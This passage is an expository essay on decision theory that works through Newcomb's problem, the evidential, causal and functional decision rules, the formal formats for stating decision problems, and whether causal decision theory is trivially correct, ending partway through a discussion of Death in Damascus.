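# Well-posed decision problems and whether causal decision theory is trivially correct for them

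## Newcomb's problem and the three families of decision theory

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Most decision theorists agree that she should work out how good an outcome to expect from each available act, then choose the act with the best expected outcome. They disagree about cases where an act is evidence of something it does not cause, and for more than fifty years they have debated these cases through thought experiments about boxes, prisoners and diseases.

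Someone has to turn such a story, or vignette, into a formal problem before a decision rule can work on it. The formal problem might be a table of payoffs, a probability distribution, a causal graph, a game tree or a computer program. It is well-posed for a given rule if it is consistent and complete enough for the rule to return a definite answer. A complete enough statement of the problem might leave nothing to argue about. It might even make causal decision theory, the rule that ranks acts by their effects, trivially correct, meaning that the causal verdict follows from what the problem stipulates with no further premise about rational choice. Judging whether this is so requires the standard example and the standard rules.

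### Two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Some time ago, a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The predictor has since gone away. The agent knows all of this and cares only about the money.

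| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the predictor has predicted, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing. But people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Nozick's dilemma was that the principle of dominance conflicted with the principle of maximising expected utility as theorists then computed it. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* cites a 2009 survey of the profession in which 31% favoured two boxes, 21% favoured one, and 47% answered "other".

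Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that only three conditions of the story are essential. First, the agent can take a thousand dollars or leave it. Second, she may also get a million dollars, but nothing she does now affects whether she gets it. Third, she gets the million if and only if some potentially predictive process, such as a simulation of her, has an outcome that would warrant predicting that she leaves the thousand. The process may run before, during or after her choice, and nobody needs to form a belief about its result. The second condition is a causal stipulation, and philosophers disagree about whether the usual version of the problem includes it.

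### Expected utility and the word "if"

The expected utility of an act is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, and U(o) is a number for how much the agent values o. The "if a" matters because the probability of an outcome can depend on the act. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that not studying is more fun in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to use the same probability of passing for both acts. Suppose she is 90% likely to pass if she studies and 20% likely if she does not, and values the outcomes at 1 (pass, no fun), −8 (fail, no fun), 5 (pass, fun) and −2 (fail,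 fun). Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

Nobody disagrees so far, but "if" has more than one meaning in English. Yudkowsky's *Causal decision theories* illustrates this with a well-known pair of sentences. Almost everyone accepts "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did", because Kennedy was certainly shot. Only someone who believes there was a second gunman should accept "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have". To judge the first sentence, we add new information to what we already know. To judge the second, we go back to the moment of the act, change it, and ask how things would have gone from there.

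Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the "if" of news. It puts the ordinary conditional probability into the formula:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

The agent supposes that she has learned she will do a, updates everything else she believes accordingly, and sees how good the world then looks. (The division requires that she give a some probability above zero.) Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the predictor's accuracy at 99%. Taking utility to be proportional to money, the sums are:

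- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing comes out far ahead, and it would still come out ahead with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is q for both choices, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,001,000 + q × 1,000, which simplifies to q > 0.5005. EDT therefore conflicts with dominance even when the predictor is barely better than a coin flip. Lewis derived this threshold in a slightly more general form, with q as the average of the agent's confidence in the prediction given each act.

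Lewis thought EDT gave the wrong answer here. In *Causal decision theory* (1988), a reprint of a 1981 paper, he objected that the noncausal theory recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news", which means choosing an act because it would be a welcome sign of something the agent can't control. A coin toss is a simpler example of how signs differ from causes. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, you have some reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first toss doesn't influence the second.

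### Causal graphs and interventions

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the other "if", and the clearest modern way to make it precise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. In a stock example that Yudkowsky goes through, the season affects whether it rains and, separately, whether a garden sprinkler is running. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, which makes it slippery. A causal graph of this example has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A causal model consists of the graph and, for every variable, the probabilities of its values given the values of its direct causes.

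The numbers in this example are invented. Half of all days fall in the dry season, when it rains on 10% of days and the sprinkler runs on 80%. The other half fall in the wet season, when it rains on 50% of days and the sprinkler runs on 20%. Within a season, rain and sprinkler are independent. Over the whole year, it rains on 30% of days. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running should conclude that there is an 80% probability that it is the dry season, and should lower her probability of rain to 18%. Someone who switches the sprinkler on herself has learned nothing about the season, so her probability of rain should stay at 30%.

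In Pearl's notation, P(rain | sprinkler on) = 0.18, while P(rain | do(sprinkler on)) = 0.30. The operation do(a), an intervention, goes like this. Delete the arrows that lead into the variable, set the variable to the value you want, leave every other mechanism as it was, and recompute whatever lies downstream. The pavement gets wet, and the season stays what it was. CDT treats the agent's own act as an intervention of this kind:

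EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

In the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition influences both her act and the prediction. The prediction fixes what is in the opaque box, and the contents of the box together with the act fix the payoff. The intervention do(one-box) deletes the arrow from the predisposition to the act. Nothing then connects the act to the contents of the box, so the probability that the box is full is the same number, p, whichever act the agent is considering:

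- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever the agent's credence p that the opaque box is full. If p is 1%, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000; if p is 99%, the figures are $990,000 and $991,000. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect this difference, although it may well affect what p the agent ought to have. Defenders of two-boxing often add a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to end up as rich as possible. The friend would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw, so the agent can work out the advice without asking.

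The founders of CDT did not use graphs. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 gave the first full published account of the split between the causal and evidential rules, followed a suggestion of Robert Stalnaker's and weighted each outcome by the probability of a counterfactual, "if I were to do a, o would result". Lewis preferred to weight by dependency hypotheses. Each of these is a complete account, as far as the agent's concerns go, of what does and does not depend causally on her present acts. If K ranges over them, the rule is:

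EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(a and K)

The credences P(K) stay fixed while the agent compares her options. In Newcomb's problem only two hypotheses matter, "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do". Assigning them credences p and 1 − p gives the sums above.

These versions can disagree, though not about Newcomb's problem. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of paying $100 for a $1 bet on a coin. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would have landed had you taken the bet. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" both get probability zero, so the Gibbard–Harper sum is zero and this absurd bet looks no worse than declining it. Lewis's version avoids this because his hypotheses can specify the chances of each result instead of the result. The two formulas agree when it is determinate what each act would lead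 to and each outcome settles everything the agent cares about. Gallow adds that the graph-based versions are counterfactual theories too, with counterfactuals that by explicit stipulation hold fixed everything except the act and its effects.

### Choosing the output of a procedure

A younger family of theories keeps the idea of an intervention and moves it. In timeless decision theory (TDT), as the online entry *Newcomb's Problem* explains it, the agent's causal model gains an extra node for a logical fact, namely what her decision algorithm outputs. This node affects both the predictor's forecast and her own act. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out as a rival to both older theories, works along the same lines. The agent intervenes on the output of the procedure she is running:

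EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(my procedure returns a)) × U(o)

The motivating example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but if the sum were different, both displays would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. They hold that it also connects a competent predictor to the agent, because the predictor has in effect run a model of her decision procedure. Supposing that the procedure returns "one box" therefore makes the box full with probability 0.99, while supposing that it returns "two boxes" makes that probability 0.01. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, respectively. These match the EDT figures, but the agent reaches them by intervening on her procedure's output rather than by treating her act as evidence.

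Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a difficulty with this move. If a procedure returns "one box" on a given input, it does so as a matter of logic, so to consider the alternative, the agent has to reason about what would follow if the procedure did something logically impossible. FDT also needs a graph of how other things depend on the procedure's output. Investigators can use Pearl's methods to discover causal arrows by observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for discovering these logical dependencies.

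In Newcomb's problem, EDT and FDT recommend one choice and CDT recommends the other. Two related cases show that the theories do not always divide this way. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological duplicate choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The CDT agent defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's, while agents who follow EDT or FDT cooperate. Lewis argued that this is Newcomb's problem with the other prisoner in the role of the predictor.

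In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives most of them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. An agent who follows CDT or FDT smokes. An agent who follows EDT, at least in its plain form, abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish this problem from Newcomb's because the lesion, unlike the predictor, does not model the agent's reasoning.

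All three rules give the same answer when the act is correlated only with things it causes, as with the student and her exam. Their answers differ when some correlation has another source. The rules have the same overall form but take different inputs. EDT needs a probability distribution, CDT needs a distribution and a causal graph or something equivalent, and FDT needs a graph with arrows leading out of a mathematical fact. Newcomb's problem, as usually stated, does not include a graph. James Joyce, himself a causal decision theorist, held that decision theories differ over "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", not over value, and Yudkowsky and Soares extend this remark to their own theory. It could mean that the theorists are applying different standards of choice to a single problem, or that each has written down a different problem and solved it correctly.

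## What a decision theory needs to be told

In 2009 a reader on the forum LessWrong, replying to the first sketch of timeless decision theory, divided a decision theory into two parts. The first is a mostly verbal method for translating a description of a real situation into a formal structure. The second is a mathematical algorithm that takes that structure and outputs a decision. The reader couldn't follow the new algorithm because its author hadn't made clear what input it took. The reader asked whether the input was one of Pearl's causal graphs with extra "logical" arrows and, if so, why the arrows would never form a loop.

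Most published decision theories supply an algorithm and leave users to translate their situation into a formal problem. A LessWrong primer, *Decision Theories*, defines a decision theory as an algorithm that takes in an agent's knowledge, goals and values and returns an action or plan. Its simple example is a chess program, which needs no such translation because a chess position is already a formal object. Thoma's *Decision Theory* starts from a less clearly defined choice, whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. The person choosing has to decide which uncertainties matter (her income, the state of the boat, how much she will miss her friends, next winter's weather at home) and how finely to divide them before she can apply any formula.

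This work is still necessary with Pearl's graphs. Another LessWrong essay, *Decision theory*, explains how to evaluate a counterfactual by setting variables in a graph, but its author admits to sweeping "under the carpet" the step from an English sentence to a list of variables to set. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, want a process that takes a problem description and identifies the best available decision. They call CDT underspecified because it is not obvious how to build a graph in which the agent's action is a single node. For example, if a machine is described in enough detail to list its transistors, somebody has to decide which transistor activity counts as its action.

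### What each format contains

Leonard Savage's format, from 1954, is a table. The rows are acts, the columns are states of the world, and each cell holds an outcome. Formally, an act f is a function from states to outcomes, and its expected utility is:

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) × P(s)

Here P(s) is the agent's probability for state s, and u is the utility of an outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, going for a stroll without an umbrella is the act that assigns a miserable wet stroll to rain and a very comfortable one to dry weather.

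P(s) does not vary with the act, so the states have to be independent of the acts. The encyclopedia describes states as features of the world over which the agent has no control, but the table doesn't record whether she controls them. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* also distinguishes three senses of "independent", which are logical (every combination of act and state is possible), probabilistic (the act is no evidence about the state) and causal (the act has no influence on the state). When the student reasoned that she would either pass or fail her exam, those states were only logically independent of her acts. Savage's formula gives EDT if the states must be probabilistically independent of the acts, and CDT if they must be causally independent.

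In Newcomb's problem, the columns "box full" and "box empty" are causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it. An evidential theorist can keep Savage's formula by drawing different columns:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, these columns are probabilistically independent of the act. The formula then gives the usual EDT figures, and neither row dominates the other. A causal theorist will reject the columns because, with the money already in place, the agent's choice affects whether the predictor is right. The causal and evidential theorists use the same formula but disagree about which states to use as columns.

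Richard Jeffrey's format, from 1965, does without special columns. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent has a single probability function and a single desirability function over them. Take any set of propositions S of which exactly one must be true. The desirability of an act A is then:

U(A) = Σ U(A and S) × P(S | A)

Every such set gives the same answer, so the modeller can use whichever is easiest. In one of the textbook's exercises, an agent chooses between £10 for sure and a coin flip that pays £20 or nothing, and nobody flips the coin if she takes the £10. A Savage table would need a column for how an unflipped coin would have landed. In Jeffrey's format, the modeller lists what the gamble might pay, £20 or nothing at 50% each, and gets an average of £10.

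Jeffrey's format contains no causal information. P(full | one box) might be high because the act fills the box or because it reveals that the box is full, and different causal graphs can have the same probability distribution. Like EDT, the format also requires every act to have a probability above zero. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate enough description of a deterministic agent gives probability zero to every act except the one she will take.

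A causal graph adds the missing arrows to the probabilities, but it doesn't settle which node the agent should think of herself as setting. The LessWrong essay *Decision theory* compares three candidates: her action, which CDT sets; the output of her algorithm, which TDT sets; and her "innards", the physical circuitry between her senses and her actions. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who sets her innards takes one box, because the predictor scanned that circuitry. Setting the innards and setting the algorithm's output lead to different choices in a prisoner's dilemma against a distant agent who runs the same algorithm but can't scan anybody. Changing the algorithm's output would change both agents' choices, but changing her innards wouldn't affect the other agent's. The method of cutting arrows and recomputing is the same for every node, so the modeller has to choose the node first.

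A graph can also leave out something that matters. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a machine that might overheat, in an environment where some actions take more computation than others. A graph that represents the machine's decision as a single node omits the information about individual transistors, and it is not obvious that CDT can then take the heat into account.

A game tree records who moves when and what they know. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, each path ends in a payoff, and an "information set" groups the points that a player can't tell apart. In the tree for Newcomb's problem, the prediction comes first, and the agent's two decision points share an information set because she can't see into the opaque box. If both boxes are transparent, the points are in separate information sets, and she can adopt a policy such as "leave the thousand if I see the million,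 and take everything otherwise". But an ordinary tree has no natural place for the predictor's accuracy. If chance makes the prediction, its probabilities are fixed at the start of the tree, and the agent's later choice can't change them. A modeller can get 99% accuracy by putting the agent's choice first and a hidden, 99% reliable prediction after it. That tree favours one-boxing, but it reverses the actual order of the prediction and the choice.

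The most detailed format gives the source code of the agent and the predictor, along with a routine that calculates the payoff. Soares and Fallenstein discuss cases of this kind, in which a researcher reads an artificial agent's code and works out whether it would give in to a demand for $100 million. The modeller does not need to stipulate the predictor's accuracy, because anyone with the programs can run them and compare the prediction with the act. However, a run produces only the act that the program returns. A decision rule has to compare at least two acts, so the modeller still has to supply a way of constructing the alternatives.

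### Consistency, completeness and neutrality

Since the formats differ so much, it helps to break "well-posed" into separate tests.

A formal problem is consistent if all its stipulations can be true together. A version of Newcomb's problem would be inconsistent if it gave a 99% probability that the box is full if the agent takes one box, a 1% probability that it is full if she takes two, and an overall probability of 99.5% that it is full. The overall probability has to be a weighted average of 99% and 1%, so it cannot exceed 99%.

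A decision problem is complete for a given rule if it contains everything the rule's formula uses. The textbook derives the causal verdict on Newcomb's problem from the payoffs and the fact that the choice has no influence on the boxes, without using probabilities. To derive the evidential verdict, it has to add how confident the agent is that the box is full given each choice. A version of the story without the predictor's track record is therefore complete for CDT but not for EDT. A bare probability distribution over choices, contents and payoffs is enough for EDT, but CDT also requires information about whether the choice influences the contents.

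A formal problem is neutral between two rules if the modeller can write it down without first settling the point the rules disagree on. Problems in Savage's format often aren't neutral. The table with columns for "right" and "wrong" is consistent, and Savage's formula gives it a definite answer, but no causal theorist would have drawn it. The plain grid of four payoffs, with no information about probability or influence, is neutral and consistent but incomplete for both EDT and CDT.

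A problem can be complete for both rules and still be impossible. One example combines the contradictory numbers above with the stipulation that the choice has no influence on the contents of the box. CDT uses the 99.5%, EDT uses the 99% and the 1%, and each returns its usual recommendation without any sign that something is wrong. A definite answer from a rule is therefore weak evidence that the problem makes sense, and weaker evidence that a rival theorist would accept it as the same problem.

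### Newcomb's problem as a program

In *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024) hope that good notation will clear up this sort of confusion. Their language has statements for drawing a value at random, conditioning on a fact (OBSERVE), and returning a result. The reader keeps a list of possible histories with their weights, removes the histories that do not fit the fact at each OBSERVE, and at the end rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to one.

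The language works well on the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors, the contestant picks the middle one, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens the left-hand door to show a goat. The program includes the host's rule for choosing a door and gives a two-thirds probability that the car is behind the right-hand door. In the "Monty Fall" variant, the host slips on a banana peel and knocks the left-hand door open by accident. The program for this variant has no rule for the host, which makes the difference in how the door came to open explicit, and the probability drops to one half.

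For Newcomb's problem, Di Lavore and colleagues put $1 in the first box and either $10 or nothing in the second. Their program draws a prediction at random, with equal chances for "one" and "both", and then separately draws a choice in the same way. This gives four histories of equal weight. The next statement observes that the prediction equals the choice:

| Prediction | Choice | Weight before observing the match | Weight after | Payoff |
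|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | 1/4 | 1/4 | $1 |
| Both | One | 1/4 | 0 | $0 |
| One | Both | 1/4 | 0 | $11 |
| One | One | 1/4 | 1/4 | $10 |

Finally, the program observes the choice. The only surviving history pays $1 if the choice is "both" and $10 if it is "one". Di Lavore and colleagues conclude that taking one box gives the higher payoff.

Observing the match already determines which payoffs are compared. Before the observation, two-boxing pays $6 on average and one-boxing pays $5, because two-boxers also get the dollar in the first box. The causal argument compares $11 with $10 if the second box is full, and $1 with $0 if it is empty. Observing the match rules out the $11 and the $0, which removes one payoff from each comparison. This leaves the $1 for a two-boxer with an empty box and the $10 for a one-boxer with a full one, which is the comparison an evidential theorist wants.

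A causal theorist might try to rescue her verdict by replacing the final observation of the choice with an intervention, but in this program that makes no difference. Suppose she deletes the random draw and sets the choice to "both". The prediction is still fifty-fifty at that point, but the match statement then removes the history in which the predictor was wrong, and the payoff is $1. If she sets the choice to "one", the payoff is $10. The match is partly an effect of the choice, though, and under CDT an agent can't hold an effect of her act fixed while she varies the act. To get her verdict, she would have to write a different program, perhaps one that draws a hidden disposition and copies it into both the prediction and the choice. That program yields the same two histories with equal weight, but intervening on the choice now gives an expected payoff of $6 for two boxes and $5 for one.

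The paper's second version, with an 80% reliable predictor, has the same structure. A matching history passes the filter with probability 4/5 and a mismatching one with probability 1/5. The expected payoff is 1/5 × $11 + 4/5 × $1 = $3 for two-boxing and 4/5 × $10 = $8 for one-boxing. Di Lavore and colleagues call it generally accepted that a naive formalisation ignoring statistical correlations gives the wrong answer. Causal theorists would not accept this so readily, because they can agree that the correlation exists and still deny that it is a reason to give up a dollar.

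Two of these authors, Di Lavore and Román, had been more explicit a year earlier. Their *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) uses the same matching constraint, presents the result as a formalisation of EDT, and leaves a comparison with causal interventions to later work. The paper also shows how much EDT's recommendation depends on the way a problem is translated. It finds that EDT takes one box even when both boxes are transparent. Defenders of functional decision theory have claimed that EDT takes both, because an agent who already sees the million does better by adding the thousand. The two answers come from different inputs. If the match is a hard constraint, no history contains both a full box and a two-boxer, so taking both boxes after seeing the million has probability zero. If the predictor is only very accurate, and the agent conditions on the full box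 before comparing her acts, either act is possible and taking both boxes pays more.

### Who should translate the vignette?

In one long forum argument about EDT, a critic challenged a defender of the theory to write down an algorithm that someone else could follow step by step. It had to take the literature's own examples (Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion) as input and produce an action. The critic thought that a procedure that couldn't accept those examples wouldn't address the problems people in the field were struggling with.

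The defender responded with the standard causal graph of Newcomb's problem and the usual CDT and EDT formulas to apply to it. The defender called this the easy part and asked whether the critic was really demanding an algorithm to turn the problem's verbal description into the graph.

There is a good case for treating that as a separate job. A decision rule should give the same answer for any two problems with the same arrows, numbers and payoffs, whatever the variables are called. Another participant recalled a professor of decision analysis who taught petroleum engineers and learned to avoid examples about oil, because if he asked them to suppose a 40% chance of striking it, somebody would want to know what kind of rock it was. The kind of rock affects whether 40% is the right figure, but he was teaching them what to do once they had the figure.

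The critic has a point too, because the standard objections to each theory are objections to what it recommends in vignettes. If a theory's defenders can change how a vignette is translated into a formal problem whenever the advice looks bad, no vignette will ever count against the theory. For example, in the textbook version of the smoking lesion, the agent values smoking at 1 and avoiding cancer at 10, and her probability of cancer is 80% if she smokes and 20% if she doesn't. The evidential expected utility is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so EDT tells her to abstain. But some defenders of EDT reply that the lesion works by causing a desire to smoke, and the agent can already feel whether she has that desire, so acting on it gives her no further evidence about the lesion. If the model includes the desire in what she knows, her probability of cancer is the same for both acts, smoking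 has the higher expected utility by 1, and EDT tells her to smoke. EDT's formula is the same in both cases, and the story as usually told doesn't settle which probabilities are right.

The two jobs are also harder to separate than the reply suggests. The forum defender objected that critics gave EDT statistics about people who had chosen by other methods, when its proper input is a model of an EDT agent's own situation. But then the modeller has to know how an EDT agent would choose before writing down the probabilities, and the agent needs the probabilities before it can choose. Another participant noticed this circularity and asked whether one should look for a fixed point, meaning a distribution and a choice that are consistent with each other, and what to do if there wasn't one. CDT avoids this difficulty because an intervention deletes the arrows into the act. Even if the modeller is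 badly wrong about how strongly the lesion inclines this agent to smoke, CDT still recommends smoking.

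## The argument that causal decision theory is correct once the causal facts are given

A modeller who has drawn the arrows and filled in the probabilities has done most of the hard work. It can then seem that CDT has nothing left to get wrong. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A well-posed problem states how likely each outcome would be if the agent performed each of the available acts.
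2. CDT recommends the act with the best expected outcome according to that statement.
3. Nothing else bears on which act she should choose.

If all three are true, CDT gives the right answer to every well-posed problem, and anyone who gets a bad answer from it must have applied it to the wrong problem.

The first premise is close to CDT's starting point. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, reprinted from 1978), Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act he considers, what would happen if he performed it.

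The second premise comes from CDT's formula, Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o). In a LessWrong discussion of Newcomb's problem, one participant identified CDT with this formula alone, and wrote that CDT doesn't describe how to come up with P(o | do(a)), only what to do with it afterwards. On this view, if an agent who uses the formula does badly, the fault must lie in her causal model. Gallow makes a similar distinction in *Decision and foreknowledge*, which discusses agents who know in advance what will come of their choices. Gallow argues that some of the special problems many philosophers have thought such cases raise for CDT aren't problems, that some are old ones in a new form, and that others are problems for our theories of subjunctive supposition (what would be so if the agent acted), not for CDT.

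For the third premise, *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* gives the example of a person who has surgery on his palm to get a better destiny. A palm might carry information about someone's destiny, but it doesn't control that destiny, so the surgery is a waste of money.

### What "trivially correct" could mean

Someone who calls CDT trivially correct might mean that it is correct by definition. If "would" in the first premise has CDT's own meaning, a problem counts as well-posed only if it supplies P(o | do(a)) for every act and outcome. CDT's formula can then evaluate every well-posed problem, but that doesn't make its recommendations right. A perverse rule of choosing the act with the worst expected causal consequences could evaluate the same problems from the same inputs. Preferring CDT to the perverse rule requires a premise about rational choice, and preferring it to EDT requires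 a further one.

CDT is obviously right wherever the agent's act correlates only with things it causes, as with the student and her exam. But this more modest claim gives CDT no advantage, because defenders of EDT and FDT could call their theories trivially correct in the same cases.

On this argument, CDT's verdict follows by dominance. If we stipulate that the choice in Newcomb's problem has no influence on what the boxes contain, then two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. A perfect predictor doesn't change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Howard Sobel's view that certainty about the prediction doesn't change the character of the problem, because a one-boxer would still have done better by taking both boxes.

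Causal theorists can also show that the verdict stays the same when the columns change. Suppose the columns are "predictor is right" and "predictor is wrong", so that neither row dominates, and p is the probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing would make the predictor right with probability p, so it is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing would make the predictor wrong with probability p, which pays $1,001,000, and right with probability 1 − p, which pays $1,000. Two-boxing is again worth exactly $1,000 more. The causal information therefore determines the verdict, which in Savage's format depended on the choice of columns.

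Still, besides the stipulated causal facts, the dominance argument needs the principle that an agent should never choose an act if another would do better whichever state obtains and she can't causally affect which one does. Evidential theorists accept dominance reasoning only when the states are also probabilistically independent of the acts, and in Newcomb's problem they aren't. Evidential theorists can therefore accept every causal fact in the problem and reject the principle. So causal decision theory's verdict isn't trivially correct in the sense of following from the stipulations alone.

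### One distribution and two causal graphs

How much depends on the causal facts, and how much on the principle, is easier to see if we hold the probabilities fixed and change only the arrows. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take one box or two, and the predictor is right 99% of the time in either case. The joint probabilities are:

| | Predictor forecasts one box | Predictor forecasts two boxes |
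|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Agent takes two boxes | 0.5% | 49.5% |

In one version of the problem, the act causes the prediction. For example, the "predictor" might be a sensor that detects which boxes the agent is taking and fills the opaque box accordingly, a moment before it opens. No arrows lead into the act, so intervening on it deletes nothing, and P(full | do(a)) equals P(full | a). CDT therefore gives the same figures as EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two.

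In another version, a hidden disposition causes both the act and the prediction, and the act has no influence on the prediction. Intervening on the act deletes the arrow from the disposition. The opaque box is then full with the probability that it has over all cases, which is 49.5% + 0.5% = 50%:

- One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
- Two boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

CDT takes one box in the first version and two in the second. The even odds affect the last two figures but not the $1,000 difference between them. If the agent were 75% likely to take one box, the opaque box would be full with probability 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 74.5%, so taking one box would be worth $745,000 and taking both would be worth $746,000.

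EDT uses only the joint probabilities, so its figures are the same in both versions. Everyone agrees about the sensor, so some of the disagreement about Newcomb's problem could be about which graph fits the story. A causal theorist who became convinced that the choice causes the prediction would take one box without changing her theory. But that can't be the whole dispute, because an evidential theorist who accepts the common-cause graph and all its numbers will still take one box, while a causal theorist who accepts them will take both.

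### Death in Damascus

The second premise assumes that the causal facts determine which act has the best expected outcome. A story that Gibbard and Harper took from literature puts this in doubt. A man in Damascus learns that he has an appointment with Death at midnight. Death, a very good predictor, has already chosen to wait in Damascus or Aleppo, depending on where he expects the man to be. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he lives if he and Death are in different cities.

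*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, 2020) gives the case a causal graph with the same shape as the causal theorist's usual graph of Newcomb's problem. The man's predisposition influences both his act and Death's location, which together determine the outcome. There is no arrow between the act and Death's location, and there are no further causal relations to add.

Suppose that survival is worth 1,000, dying is worth 0, and Death is never wrong. Let x be the man's credence that he will stay in Damascus. Since Death always predicts correctly, x is also his credence that Death is in Damascus. Intervening on the act leaves Death where he is, so the man uses the same x to evaluate both options:

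- Stay: (1 − x) × 1,000
- Flee: x × 1,000

Staying is better if x is below one half, and fleeing is better if x is above it. A man who is 90% sure that he will stay should value staying at 100 and fleeing at 900. If he is 90% sure that he will flee, the values are reversed. The switch comes at one half even if Death is fallible. If Death's accuracy is q, the probability that Death is in Damascus is qx + (1 − q)(1 − x), which exceeds one half exactly when x does, as long as Death does better than chance.

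In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead whatever the agent's credence about her own act, even though that credence also affects how likely she thinks it is that the opaque box is full. In Damascus, the advantage of staying is 1,000 × (1 − 2x), which changes sign at x = 1/2.

A defender of the argument could treat x as one more number for the modeller to supply, since a causal model does include the probabilities of the predisposition. Given x, CDT's formula returns a definite answer, but that answer is evidence about what the man will do. Suppose he is 90% sure that he will stay, and he works out that he should flee. If he expects to act on such conclusions, he can no longer be 90% sure that he will stay. Once his credence that he will stay falls below one half, CDT recommends staying instead. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* describes the result as an infinite loop,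 in which the agent feels an impulse to go to one city, concludes that Death is waiting there, and feels an impulse to go to the other.

The loop stops if the agent acts on whatever credences he had when he began deliberating. This always yields an answer, but it lets him ignore information he has just gained by reasoning. Arbital discusses a related case in which a CDT agent who never updates during deliberation buys a ticket for a dollar. After acting, she predictably comes to regard it as worthless and sells it back for a cent.

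Most causal theorists have instead added to the formula. Paul Weirich and William Harper proposed that the agent look for a self-ratifying option, one that maximises expected utility on the supposition that he takes it. Neither city qualifies, because supposing that he will be there makes the other look better. A coin toss qualifies if Death can't predict how the coin will land. On the supposition that the man will toss it, Death is equally likely to be in either city, and no option has a higher expected value than the coin's 500. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, though, that this leaves open what he should do if he has no such coin.

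Another approach, which Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce took from Brian Skyrms's work on deliberation, is for the man to keep revising his credences until they settle. Levinstein and Soares work through a version in which fleeing costs $1 and the man values his life at $1,000. If x is his credence that he will stay, staying is worth 1,000 × (1 − x) and fleeing is worth 1,000x − 1. If he begins 90% sure that he will stay, the values are 100 and 899. He becomes somewhat more confident that he will flee, recalculates, and continues until the two values are equal, at x = 0.5005.

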